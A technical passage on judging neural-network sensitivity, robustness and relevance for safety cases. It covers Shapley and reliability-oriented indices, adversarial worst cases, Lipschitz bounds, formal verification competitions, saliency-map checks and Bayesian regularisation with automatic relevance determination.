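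Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, use a linear function to show that when inputs are dependent, the parts of the decomposition become correlated and their variances no longer add up to the total. For example, if f = x₁ + x₂, where each input has variance 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9, the variance of f is 3.8. Either input alone predicts most of the other, so each has a first-order index of 0.95, and the two indices add up to 190% of the variance. Once one input is known, the other adds little, so each total-effect index is only 0.05. With independent inputs, a total-effect index can never be smaller than the first-order index. An assessor who discarded every input with a total-effect index of 0.05 would discard both inputs here, even though together they fully determine the output.

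The sampling scheme also fails, because replacing one column of A with a column of B breaks the link between that input and the others and so creates combinations that never occur. Suppose that two of a network's inputs are the lowest and highest glucose readings of the past hour, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The lowest can't exceed the highest. If all permitted pairs are equally likely, but the analyst draws each reading separately from its own distribution, one pair in six is impossible. The network was never trained on such pairs, so its outputs for them are arbitrary, yet they still affect the indices.

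Shapley effects are one repair. They borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The inputs are the members, and the value of a group u is the share of the variance that the group explains, v(u) = Var(E(f | x_u)) / Var(f). The analyst adds the inputs one at a time, records how much v rises when input i joins, and averages that rise over every possible order:

Shᵢ = (1/d) Σ_u (v(u with i) − v(u)) / C(d−1, |u|)

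The sum covers every group u that excludes i, |u| is the group's size, and C(d−1, |u|) is the number of groups of that size. In the correlated example, x₁ contributes 0.95 if it is added first and 0.05 if it is added second, so its Shapley effect is the average, 0.5. By symmetry, the effect of x₂ is also 0.5. The effects are never negative and always add up to 1. With independent inputs, each interaction is split equally among the inputs involved, as Owen and Prieur note, so the effects in f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃ are 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7.

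Shapley effects can assign variance to an input that the network does not use. If f = x₁, so that the network ignores x₂, x₂ still gets a share of ρ²/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two inputs. At ρ = 0.9, that is 40% of the variance. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, report that this is called "Shapley's joke". Their alternative, the proportional marginal effect, replaces the equal split with a proportional one. With two inputs, it divides the variance in proportion to their total-effect indices, so an unused input gets none. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023), which applied both measures to estimates of organ dose from CT scans, recommends using them together.

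An input that the network does not use can still have a large Shapley effect if it is correlated with one that the network does use. This is known as Shapley's joke, and it matters in a safety case because a sensor fault breaks the correlation. If two sensors measure the same temperature and the network uses only one of them, their Shapley effects are almost equal in normal operation, which could be mistaken for evidence of redundancy. A fault in the unused sensor does not change the output, but a fault in the other one does, because the network does not use the healthy sensor's reading. Shapley effects describe how the output varies in normal operation, so a claim about redundancy also needs tests with simulated faults.

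Shapley effects are also hard to calculate. A network with d inputs has 2ᵈ − 1 groups of inputs, which is 1,023 for ten inputs and more than a billion for thirty. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) reduces the number of runs to (d + 1)N by sampling N random orders of the inputs. If the inputs are correlated, however, the analyst has to draw some of them conditionally on the values of others, which requires a model of how all the inputs vary together.

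### Images and learned features

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Computing Sobol's indices for all of them would take 4.8 million runs per photograph, even with N = 32. Fel and colleagues therefore vary regions of the image instead. They lay an 11 by 11 grid over it and give each of the 121 cells a random number between 0 and 1, which sets how far the cell fades towards a uniform shade. These numbers are the inputs, and they are independent by construction. With N = 32, this method takes 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs per image.

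To test the resulting importance maps, Fel and colleagues removed pixels from 2,000 ImageNet photographs, most important first, and tracked the network's score for the chosen class. If a map is right, the score drops quickly, so a low deletion score is good. For ResNet50V2, a common image classifier, the results were:

| Method | Access needed | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Total-effect index | outputs only | 0.121 |
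| Integrated gradients | weights | 0.123 |
| RISE | outputs only | 0.127 |
| Random order | none | 0.235 |
| Occlusion | outputs only | 0.350 |

Integrated gradients adds up derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one, RISE averages the results of random on-off masks, and occlusion hides one region at a time. The total-effect index beat RISE on all four networks in the study, with about half of RISE's 8,000 runs. In a separate timing test, the index took 6.4 seconds per image, compared with 13.2 for RISE. Integrated gradients did better than the index on three of the four networks, so the main advantage of the index is that it works without the network's weights.

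The result for occlusion is suspicious. An uninformative map should score about the same as a random order, but occlusion did far worse than random on every network, which suggests that its ranking was reversed. Its poor score is therefore weak evidence that interactions between regions matter. In the same study's tests on film reviews, occlusion scored best, but the choice of disturbance made more difference than the choice of method. The random masks removed half the words on average, and when Fel and colleagues changed them to remove about 5%, the score for the language model BERT improved from 0.662 to 0.527, about the same as occlusion's 0.531.

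With N = 32, each index is based on 32 comparisons, which is enough to rank regions but not to estimate their shares precisely. The map covers only one image. It could reveal that a runway detector relies on the grass beside the runway, but a general claim about the detector would need maps for a representative set of images. Cameras also don't normally produce disturbances like the faded squares.

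Another way to reduce the number of inputs is to disturb features that the network has learned instead of pixels. In *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks*, Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues (2022) extracted two features from each of three layers and divided each feature's values into intervals. They then fitted a Bayesian network, meaning a diagram of variables linked by probability tables, not a neural network with uncertain weights. To test a feature, they moved it to a neighbouring interval for every training example and measured how much the probabilities of the examples changed. The six features scored between 0.142 and 0.448 on one measure of distance, but a different feature scored highest on another. The score measures how unusual the altered combination of features is, not how far the network's decision moves, so it is better suited to choosing test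 cases than to supporting a claim about outputs.

### Inputs that matter only in rare dangerous states

Variance mostly reflects ordinary variation, whereas a safety case is about rare events. Suppose that a network's output is y = x₁ + 10x₂ and that any value above 5 is dangerous. x₁ is uniform between −1 and 1, while x₂ is normally 0 but takes the value 1 once in 100,000 cases, independently of x₁. x₁ contributes 0.333 to the output variance and x₂ contributes 0.001, so x₂ has a total-effect index of only 0.3%, even though it causes every dangerous output. An estimate from N = 1,000 would probably miss the effect of x₂ altogether, because there is a 98% chance that x₂ is 0 in all 2,000 samples.

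The remedy is to analyse the failure instead of the output. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, distinguish two ways to do this. Target sensitivity analysis replaces the output with an indicator that is 1 when y exceeds the threshold t and 0 otherwise, and then calculates the usual indices for the indicator. If p is the probability of failure, the indicator's variance is p(1 − p), and the first-order target index is

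T-Sᵢ = Var(P(y > t | xᵢ)) / (p(1 − p))

In the example, this is 1 for x₂ and 0 for x₁. Conditional sensitivity analysis measures what drives the output among only the cases that failed. In those cases x₂ is always 1, so all the remaining variation comes from x₁ and the ranking is reversed. Target analysis is the right method for supporting a claim that failures are rare, and conditional analysis for a claim about how severe they are.

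First-order target indices can be low even for inputs that are necessary for a failure. Suppose that a failure requires two independent inputs to be abnormally high at once and that each is abnormally high 1% of the time. The failure probability p is then one in 10,000. Each input has a first-order target index of about 1% and a total-effect target index of about 99%, because neither can cause a failure without the other. Many serious accidents happen this way, so a low first-order target index does not justify dismissing an input. Il Idrissi and colleagues apply the Shapley rule to the failure indicator, which gives each input 50% in this example and also works when inputs are correlated. However, these target Shapley effects can still give a share to an unused input.

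The main difficulty is finding enough failures. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) calculate in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* that estimating a failure probability near 10⁻ʳ to within 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² random samples, or ten million for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 cases. Engineers can run a small network that many times, but not one connected to a detailed simulation of an aircraft, since one run of an engineering simulation can take days. They therefore use methods such as importance sampling, which draws more samples near the failure region and corrects for this afterwards.

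Monteiro and colleagues, writing for industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, reuse the failures that such a search has already found. They compare how common each input value is among the failures with how common it is overall, and calculate the target Shapley effects from those ratios without running the model again. They also use the failures to derive an error bound. Earlier methods typically handled fewer than ten inputs. This one is meant for more, but it requires estimating probability distributions in many dimensions, which is difficult. If a network fails in two separate regions and the search finds only one, the target effects may also describe that region accurately but omit the inputs responsible for failures in the other.

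## What a sensitivity score says about robustness

Sensitivity and robustness are different properties, though developers sometimes offer a low sensitivity score as evidence that a network is robust. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), defines the two separately, along with two other properties. It gives each property a criterion, which sets out what the developer has to specify and check. Most of the criteria refer to a domain, a set of possible inputs with stated limits.

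| Property | Question | What the developer specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Does the output stay the same over the domain? | The domain, the possible outputs and the expected result |
| Sensitivity | How much does the output vary over the domain? | The domain and a limit on the variation |
| Relevance | Which inputs influence the output most? | The domain and the expected order, or a method for judging it |
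| Reachability | Can the system get into a given state by acting on the network's outputs step by step? | The starting states, the states to avoid or reach, and a model of the environment |

For the insulin pump, a sensitivity criterion might be that the dose varies by no more than half a unit while the glucose reading varies within the sensor's tolerance. A relevance criterion might be that glucose matters more than the time of day. A reachability criterion might be that the pump, dosing hour after hour, never drives a simulated patient's blood sugar dangerously low. A stability criterion suits networks that make decisions, such as one that classifies readings as "low" or "not low".

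The scores in the previous two sections mostly concern relevance, because they rank inputs. A derivative is closer to the standard's idea of sensitivity, but it describes only one point, and the criterion has to hold over a whole domain. Assessors should also check which meaning of "sensitive" a supplier has used. The standard defines sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies, but a note beneath the definition reverses this meaning, so that a more sensitive network is less likely to change its outputs when the input changes are informative.

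### Ten thousand small effects

Suppose a network computes a linear score s = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ from 10,000 inputs, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one input by 0.01 moves the score by 0.0001. If the inputs are independent and equally variable, each has a Sobol index of 1/10,000. A method that scores inputs one at a time would not flag any of them.

All the inputs can also change at once, each by 0.01 up or down. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel, and the standard deviation of the score is √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. If each change has the same sign as its weight, nothing cancels and the score moves by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0. This worst case is a hundred times the typical case and ten thousand times the effect of any single input.

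The second set of changes is an adversarial perturbation, a small input change chosen to cause the worst possible output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in 2014 that this kind of adding up explains why changes too small to see can make an accurate image classifier fail. For any network that is nearly linear over the disturbance, with gradient g and changes of size ε to every input,

typical change ≈ ε √(Σᵢ gᵢ²)

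worst change ≈ ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|

With d inputs, the second figure is at most √d times the first. That limit is 2.8 times for the eight-input diabetes network and 388 times for a photograph with 150,528 values, so low scores are much less misleading for a network that reads a few sensors than for one that reads camera images.

Disturbances with a common cause, like the shared power supply in the earlier sensor example, can also produce large aligned changes without an attacker. If 60% of the weights are positive and brighter light raises every input by 0.01, the score moves by 0.2, which is twenty times the typical effect of random noise.

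Even a proof about each input separately would not establish robustness to changes in many inputs at once. *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, by Grese and Pasareanu in guidance from the University of York, defines sensitivity as the smallest change to one input that alters the prediction, and local robustness as the smallest such change to the input as a whole. If the prediction changes when the score moves by 0.5, a single input would have to move by 50, but if all the inputs move together, each needs to move by only 0.005.

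### What the size of the Jacobian predicts

Low sensitivity tends to go with good performance on new data. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained thousands of image classifiers on four data sets. For each network, they calculated the Jacobian of the class probabilities at each test image and took the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The average over the test images is the network's Jacobian norm. Almost all the networks classified every training image correctly, so they differed mainly in how well they generalised. On all four data sets, networks with smaller norms tended to generalise better. Training on random labels raised the norm, while adding shifted copies of the training images lowered it.

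That correlation does not establish robustness to adversarial perturbations. Novak and colleagues state that the norm measures average-case sensitivity, the typical response to small random noise. The 10,000-input score and a score with one weight of 1 and 9,999 weights of zero both have a norm of 1, but the worst case is 1.0 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

A low norm at a particular image also doesn't show that the network classified it correctly. Novak and colleagues found misclassified images with norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. Saturation is the likely reason. A two-class network typically passes its score through the logistic curve to get a probability, and the slope of that curve is tiny whenever the network is confident, whether or not it is right. Multiplying the score by 10 changes none of the network's decisions, but where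 the score was 2, it reduces the slope of the probability from 0.105 to 0.00000002. A developer could present this five-million-fold reduction as an improvement.

Images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, so a high norm is a useful warning. The study covered only fully connected networks that classify images, and Novak and colleagues caution against extending the result to tasks such as weather forecasting, where there may be less reason to expect the true function to be insensitive.

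### Bounding the worst case

Attacking the network is one way to investigate the worst case. Projected gradient descent, a common attack, takes small steps in the direction that increases the error fastest and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the permitted region. Finding a bad input proves that the network is not robust within that region, but the attack can fail to find one even if it exists.

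A Lipschitz bound can rule out what the attack missed. It is a number L that limits how fast the output can change anywhere in a region:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the size of the disturbance. If a decision changes only when the score moves by at least m, no disturbance smaller than m/L can change it. In the 10,000-input example, L is 100 when size is measured as the largest change to any one input. A margin of m = 0.5 then gives a safe radius of m/L = 0.005, which is exact for this example.

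For a real network, the simplest method multiplies together the largest factors by which each layer can magnify a change. This takes little computation even for large networks, but the result can be far too high, because the change that one layer magnifies most is rarely the one that the next layer magnifies most. For y = tanh(x − 1) − tanh(x + 1), the small network on which Olden's score failed, the method gives L = 2, but the steepest slope is about 0.93. If each of ten layers inflated the bound by the same factor, the bound would be about two thousand times too high and the safe radius two thousand times too small.

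Some researchers instead estimate the steepest slope by extrapolating from a sample of slopes. A draft of the next part of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), recommends such estimates for comparing networks but not as an absolute assessment. This is sensible because the samples may miss the steepest point, and an estimate that is too low can't guarantee robustness.

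Formal verification usually gives tighter results. The developer writes the requirement as a mathematical statement about every input in a region, and a program called a verifier searches for a proof or a counterexample, though it may run out of time before finding either.

Here is a very small case. Many modern networks use the ReLU curve, max(0, z), which is flat below zero and rises in a straight line above it. Take one input x between −1 and 1 and

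y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. The verifier first passes the range of x through the network. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, but this only shows that y lies between 0 and 2, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second unit is 0, and if x is below 0, the first unit is 0. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the requirement.

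The splitting makes verification computationally demanding. Each unit that could be on either side of zero may double the number of cases, so 300 undecided units could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, cases. In practice, most units stay on one side throughout a small region, and good bounds eliminate many cases at once. A larger region leaves more units undecided.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018) reported in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* that an exact method could take hours on a network with up to a few thousand units. Their faster method used looser bounds and ran on a laptop. They measured sensitivity as the volume of a box that contains all the outputs a disturbance can cause. This is a worst-case measure, but it can still give a lower sensitivity to a network with a much larger possible error. For example, a network whose two outputs vary by 10 and 0.001 has a volume of 0.01, while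 one whose outputs each vary by 0.5 has a volume of 0.25.

### What verifiers can handle

An annual competition gives a more recent picture. In 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the organisers ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe networks that range from 100 parameters to 138 million, including these:

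| Network's task | Parameters | Permitted disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a small quadrotor stable | 275 | ranges of 6 inputs |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | ranges of 5 inputs |
| Estimating the remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | for robustness, 5% to 40% on 2 to 16 inputs |
| Classifying small photographs with a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 1/255 of the colour range on every value |
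| Classifying full-size photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values |

The organisers set these problems, but a tool may fail to solve many of them. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. One set includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and the VGG-16 problems range from changing one pixel to changing the entire image. The vision transformers are small, with two or three layers, and correctly classify only about 60% of undisturbed photographs. None of the networks is a large language model. One set concerns safety filters for chatbots, but the verifier checks only a classifier with 128 hidden units, not the language model that turns each sentence into numbers for the classifier.

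The proofs take a moderate amount of computing. Most teams in 2026 used a rented machine with one graphics processor, and the time limits averaged about two and a half minutes per problem. The limit for the aircraft collision networks was 116 seconds, although some of the original proofs had taken days. α,β-CROWN won in both years by using a graphics processor to combine the two steps in the small example, passing ranges through the network and splitting into cases.

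A proof is only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. Nobody knows the answers to most hard problems in advance, so the organisers include one set with planted counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary attacks. A developer who submits a proof as evidence should report how the verifier performs on such tests.

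Rounding also complicates verification, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the computer that runs the network rounds at every step. For 2026, the organisers stopped accepting inputs even slightly outside the permitted region as counterexamples, because a tool could use one to wrongly claim to refute a property that another tool had correctly proved. Ladner and colleagues concede that results for cases very close to the limit can still depend on the software that runs the network. A proof made on a workstation may no longer apply if the developer moves the network to a chip with lower precision.

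### Why a local proof stays local

ISO/IEC distinguishes local properties, which concern inputs near one sample, from global properties, which cover all possible inputs. Developers more often verify local properties because they are easier to specify, but a local guarantee does not extend to other samples. Suppose a verifier proves that the pump's network gives a safe dose for every glucose reading between 5.8 and 6.2. A network that gave the same doses in that range but a lethal dose at 6.3 would also pass, because the proof places no condition on the network's behaviour outside the range.

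For images, the regions are tiny. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a small photograph by up to 1/255 covers about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸ of all possible images. That fraction exaggerates the problem, since nearly all possible images are noise that no camera would record. But a passing shadow can change many pixels by far more than 1/255, so even a second photograph of the same scene may fall outside the region.

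A stability proof, like a low sensitivity score, doesn't show that the output is correct. If the network gives the wrong answer for the original photograph, a proof that its answer stays the same throughout the region shows that it gives that wrong answer for every image in the region.

Verification can also cover larger regions. Grese and Pasareanu describe a method that groups similar training examples with the same label and verifies the network around the centre of each group. During use, the system can then check whether an input falls within a verified region and treat the output with more caution if it doesn't. When the inputs are few and have a physical meaning, as in the collision networks, a developer can sometimes verify the operating range directly. For the pump, a proof that the dose stays below a stated limit whenever glucose is low, for every permitted combination of the other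 inputs, would be much stronger evidence than thousands of proofs around individual readings.

### Counting the bad perturbations

Many safety cases can tolerate a failure if it is rare enough. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, reviews methods that estimate what fraction of disturbances change the output, instead of whether any disturbance can. For an input x and random disturbed versions x′ within a distance γ of it,

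PR(x, γ) = P(f(x′) = f(x))

A value of 0.9999 means that one random disturbance in 10,000 changes the output.

The network in the 10,000-input example is extremely robust to random noise but fragile under attack. Suppose that a change of 0.1 in the score is dangerous. An attacker can cause one by altering only 1,000 of the inputs. If every input instead changes independently and at random by ±0.01, the probability of a dangerous change is below one in 10²¹, by Hoeffding's inequality.

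Zhao argues that worst-case assessment is often unnecessary when nobody is attacking the system, and links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety. This is reasonable if the random disturbances resemble the real ones. The figure of one in 10²¹ depends on the inputs varying independently. If 60% of the weights are positive, the brighter light described earlier moves the score by 0.2 and causes the dangerous change every time it occurs.

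If the fraction is small, estimating it takes many runs. After n random disturbances without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the true fraction is below about 3/n, so a limit of one in a million requires three million runs for each input x. Multi-level splitting needs fewer runs. It keeps the disturbed inputs that come closest to failing, varies them further and repeats, so that it estimates a probability of one in a million as, for example, the product of six probabilities of one in ten. It can overlook a failure region that lies in a different direction from the near misses.

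The draft ISO/IEC standard requires the developer to set the acceptable probability beforehand. According to the standard, statistical methods can search the whole input space but, unlike formal methods, cannot provide guarantees. Some tools offer both kinds of method. NNV, a competitor in 2025, has an option based on conformal prediction, which uses sampled outputs to set a range. Kaulen and colleagues note that this option handles larger networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Zhao found that nearly all the research concerned image classification and that no benchmark existed for comparing the estimates.

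### Whether importance maps can be trusted

In ISO/IEC's example of a relevance criterion for images, the pixels that matter most in identifying a vehicle should be on the vehicle, for instance on its wheels. Checking this requires an importance map, or saliency map, like those in the previous section. The simplest kind shows the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Plain derivatives and Grad-CAM, which uses a late layer of the network, passed these checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back to the pixels, produced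 almost the same map even when the later layers were random. Its maps looked convincing largely because they traced the edges of objects, which a program can do without a trained network.

Later researchers questioned the test itself. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of tasks had confounded some of the results. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed that uninformative, noise-like maps pass easily because they change completely whenever the weights do. They also showed that strong signals from the early layers tend to stay strong when the later layers are random, so even a faithful map should keep some of its appearance. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed fixes in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, including checking whether the map becomes more complex once all the weights are random. Passing the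 original test is therefore weak evidence that a map is right, although a map that fails is still suspect.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* that invisibly small changes to an image can also move the area a map highlights without changing the predicted class. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) attributed this to the curvature of the network's function, and reported that smoothing the function made the maps harder to manipulate. If they are right, a derivative map may be accurate both before and after the change, because the derivatives have changed too. The smoothed map is more stable, but it describes a slightly different function from the deployed network's.

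Relevance claims are seriously difficult to support because a relevance criterion should hold over a domain under the 2023 standard, but the 2025 draft of the next part describes relevance analysis as valid for one input at a time. The draft also warns that people who generalise from a few maps amplify their own bias. Even if the mapping method is sound, a hundred maps from clear daytime photographs are poor evidence about what the network uses in fog.

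## How Bayesian regularisation changes a network

Unlike sensitivity analysis, which describes an already trained network, Bayesian regularisation changes the network. It adds a penalty on large weights to the training error and infers the strength of that penalty from the data. The resulting network is usually smoother and responds less to small disturbances, which a developer may want to cite in a safety case. But the penalty can also remove responses that the application needs, because it acts on rare, real signals as well as noise.

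### Weight decay as a prior

Suppose that each target is the output of an ideal network plus Gaussian noise with variance 1/β. For given weights w, the probability of the training data is then proportional to exp(−βE_D), where E_D is the sum-of-squares error defined earlier. Suppose also that, before seeing any data, the developer expects each weight to come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/α. This is the prior, and it is proportional to exp(−αE_W), where E_W = ½ Σ w² is half the sum of all the squared weights. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior, the distribution over the weights once the data are taken into account:

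posterior ∝ exp(−(βE_D + αE_W))

The most probable weights are therefore the ones that minimise

M(w) = βE_D + αE_W

Engineers call the second term weight decay because it shrinks every weight in proportion to its size at each training step. Many use it simply because it reduces overfitting. In the Bayesian derivation, 1/√α is the size the developer expects a typical weight to have, so α = 4 corresponds to weights of about 0.5.

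Weight decay limits sensitivity as well. In a tanh network with one hidden layer and one output, every slope g′(zⱼ) is at most 1, so the length of the gradient can't exceed √(Σv²) × √(Σw²). This product is at most ½(Σv² + Σw²), which equals E_W if the penalty leaves out the bias terms. Like the layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound, this limit is usually loose, but it holds for every input.

Lowering the limit on the derivative can still raise the derivative at some operating points. The function tanh(3x) has a slope of only 0.03 at x = 1, because the unit is saturated there. Halving the weight to 1.5 halves the maximum slope from 3 to 1.5, but raises the slope at x = 1 to 0.27. Someone who compared derivatives only at that point would conclude that weight decay had made the network nine times more sensitive.

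### Choosing the strength of the penalty

*Bayesian Interpolation* (MacKay, 1992) shows what happens when α is wrong. MacKay fitted a curve made of 60 adjustable humps to noisy points. At α = 6,000 the curve was too flat to follow the data, and at a very small α it oscillated to fit the noise. At α = 2.5 it followed the trend.

The usual way to find a good value is to train with several and keep the one that gives the lowest error on held-back data. MacKay instead calculated how probable the training data are for each α, averaged over all the weights that the prior allows:

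P(D | α, β) = ∫ P(D | w, β) P(w | α) dw

The marginal likelihood, which Bayesians often call "the evidence", is unrelated to evidence in a safety case. It is low when α is very large, because then no likely set of weights fits the data. It is also low when α is very small, because the prior then covers a huge range of weights and nearly all of them fit badly. The best α lies in between and can be found without held-back data.

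Nobody can solve this integral exactly for a neural network, so MacKay approximated the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the most probable weights. This is the Laplace approximation. The width of the Gaussian depends on how sharply M curves around its minimum. Let λ₁ to λ_k be the curvatures of βE_D along k perpendicular directions in the space of weights (the eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives). A large λ means that moving the weights in that direction soon spoils the fit, so the data determine the weights well in that direction. The prior adds α to every curvature. The result, for N training examples, is

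log P(D | α, β) ≈ −αE_W − βE_D − ½ Σₐ log(λₐ + α) + (k/2) log α + (N/2) log β + constant

Setting the slopes with respect to α and β to zero gives

γ = Σₐ λₐ / (λₐ + α)

α = γ / (2E_W)

β = (N − γ) / (2E_D)

MacKay calls γ the number of well-determined parameters. A direction adds almost 1 to γ if its λ is much larger than α, and almost nothing if its λ is much smaller. The formula for β sets the noise variance to the total squared error divided by N − γ. The divisor is smaller than N because each fitted quantity absorbs some of the noise, which is also why statisticians divide by N − 1 when they estimate a variance around a mean taken from the same data.

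Because α and β depend on the weights and the weights depend on α and β, the procedure is a loop:

1. Choose starting values for α, β and the weights.
2. Train the network to minimise βE_D + αE_W.
3. Find the curvatures λ at the minimum.
4. Calculate γ.
5. Calculate new values of α and β from the formulas above.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when α and β no longer change.

In MacKay's example, the marginal likelihood put α between 1.3 and 5.0 (one standard deviation either way). He also chose α by test error on two test sets, each more than twice the size of the training set, and the best values were more widely scattered. The example covers only one curve and one data set, but it shows why the method appeals to developers with little data.

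Step 3 takes the most computation. Foresee and Hagan's *Gauss-Newton Approximation to Bayesian Learning* (1997) estimates the curvatures from first derivatives, which the Levenberg–Marquardt training algorithm already calculates. It also updates α and β after every training step instead of after every complete run. MATLAB offers this version as the function trainbr, so "Bayesian regularisation" in an engineering report may well refer to this version if the report gives no further detail.

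An assessor should ask for the final value of γ. If a network has 21 parameters and γ is 20.5, the penalty barely constrained the network. If γ is 9, the data determined fewer than half of the 21 directions in parameter space and the prior determined the rest, so the choice of prior needs a justification.

### Two sensors that agree in training

Suppose two redundant sensors measure the same temperature, and a single linear unit, trained on 100 examples, estimates it as y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The readings have a standard deviation of 1, and the two sensors typically differ by only 0.02. The noise in the targets also has a standard deviation of 1, so β = 1.

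Training without a penalty (least squares) gives the weights (10, −9). They add up to 1, so the output is right whenever the sensors agree. The weights are large and opposite in sign because the noise in the targets happened to match the tiny differences between the sensors. The curvature of the data term is 200 in the direction where both weights rise together and 0.02 in the direction where one rises as the other falls.

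For a linear model, the penalty multiplies the component of the weights in each direction by λ/(λ + α). With α = 1:

| Direction | λ | Component before | Factor | Component after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, (w₁ + w₂)/√2 | 200 | 0.707 | 0.995 | 0.704 |
| Disagreement, (w₁ − w₂)/√2 | 0.02 | 13.4 | 0.020 | 0.263 |

Converted back, the weights are about (0.68, 0.31). The factors sum to γ, about 1.01, so the data determined one combination of the two weights and left the other combination almost undetermined.

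If sensor 2 drifts upwards by 0.1, the output with the original weights moves by −0.9, nine times the drift and in the wrong direction. With the new weights, it moves by 0.03. This improvement doesn't show in the typical training error, which rises by less than 2%, and would barely show on held-back data. If the right answer is the average of the two sensors, the mean squared error on new data falls from about 1.04 to 1.00. The difference between a dangerous network and a sound one becomes clear only when the sensors disagree, so a developer who wants to claim this benefit has to simulate the drift.

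The value α = 1 was a guess. The formula for α gives 1.8 at the next step, and repeating the loop with β fixed brings α to about 1.97 and the weights to (0.59, 0.40). With these weights, a drift of 0.1 moves the output by 0.04.

A penalty that is far too strong would look even better in the drift test. At α = 200 the weights are (0.25, 0.25) and the drift moves the output by only 0.025. But the weights sum to 0.5, so the output shows only half of any real change in temperature.

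The method would also do harm if the small differences between the sensors were meaningful. For example, if the sensors measured the pressure on either side of a filter and the network had to detect a blockage, the pressure drop would be the signal, and large opposite weights might be correct. These data can't show whether they are, because the least-squares component of 13.4 has a standard error of about 7 and so is less than two standard errors from zero. The prior therefore keeps the weights small. An engineer who knows that the difference matters should supply it to the network as a separate input, rescaled so that it doesn't need a large weight.

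### A separate penalty for each input

A single α treats all the inputs alike. Automatic relevance determination, which MacKay and Radford Neal developed in the 1990s, gives each input its own penalty αᵢ on all the weights that leave it:

αᵢ = γᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼᵢ²

Here γᵢ is the part of γ that belongs to those weights. If an input does little to improve the fit, its weights shrink. This raises αᵢ, which shrinks the weights further, until the input has almost no effect. After training, the inputs can be ranked by their values of 1/√αᵢ. MacKay used the method in his winning entry to a competition on predicting a building's energy use.

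Automatic relevance determination is in effect a sensitivity analysis built into training. Unlike the earlier methods, it alters the network as it ranks the inputs, and it scores the size of the weights rather than their effect on the output. A tanh unit needs large input weights to produce a nonlinear response, because small ones keep it in the nearly linear central part of its curve. It can produce a linear response with a small input weight and a large output weight. An input with a weak nonlinear effect can therefore outrank one with a strong linear effect, so total-effect indices calculated for the finished network are a useful check on the ranking.

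The method can also undo the benefit in the two-sensor example. If the sensors agree exactly in training, the marginal likelihood of the linear model depends only on 1/α₁ + 1/α₂, so it is the same whether the sensors share the weight equally or one has all of it. The data then give no reason to keep both, and the final weights may depend on where training started. With a shared penalty, by contrast, E_W is lowest when the weight is divided equally.

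The most serious danger concerns inputs that hardly varied in training. Suppose that one input is a fire alarm that read 0 in every training example. Changing its weights has no effect on any output in the data, so λ is zero for those weights, and any positive penalty reduces them to zero. The trained network ignores the alarm. (Without a penalty the weights would keep their random starting values, and the network would respond to the alarm arbitrarily, which is no better.)

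Separate penalties make the problem worse if the alarm did sound in a few examples that the other inputs already explained. The alarm's αᵢ then grows very large and the alarm ranks last, so a developer may delete it as irrelevant. If a fire then starts that the other sensors miss, the network can't respond. With a shared α, the alarm's weights would remain uncertain and the error bar would widen when the alarm sounded, but a very large αᵢ prevents this.

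A low relevance score should be reported with the number of training examples in which the input took each value listed in the hazard analysis. If that number is zero or close to it, the score doesn't show how important the input is in an emergency. When such an input is an alarm, it is usually safer to connect it to a simple rule that overrides the network.

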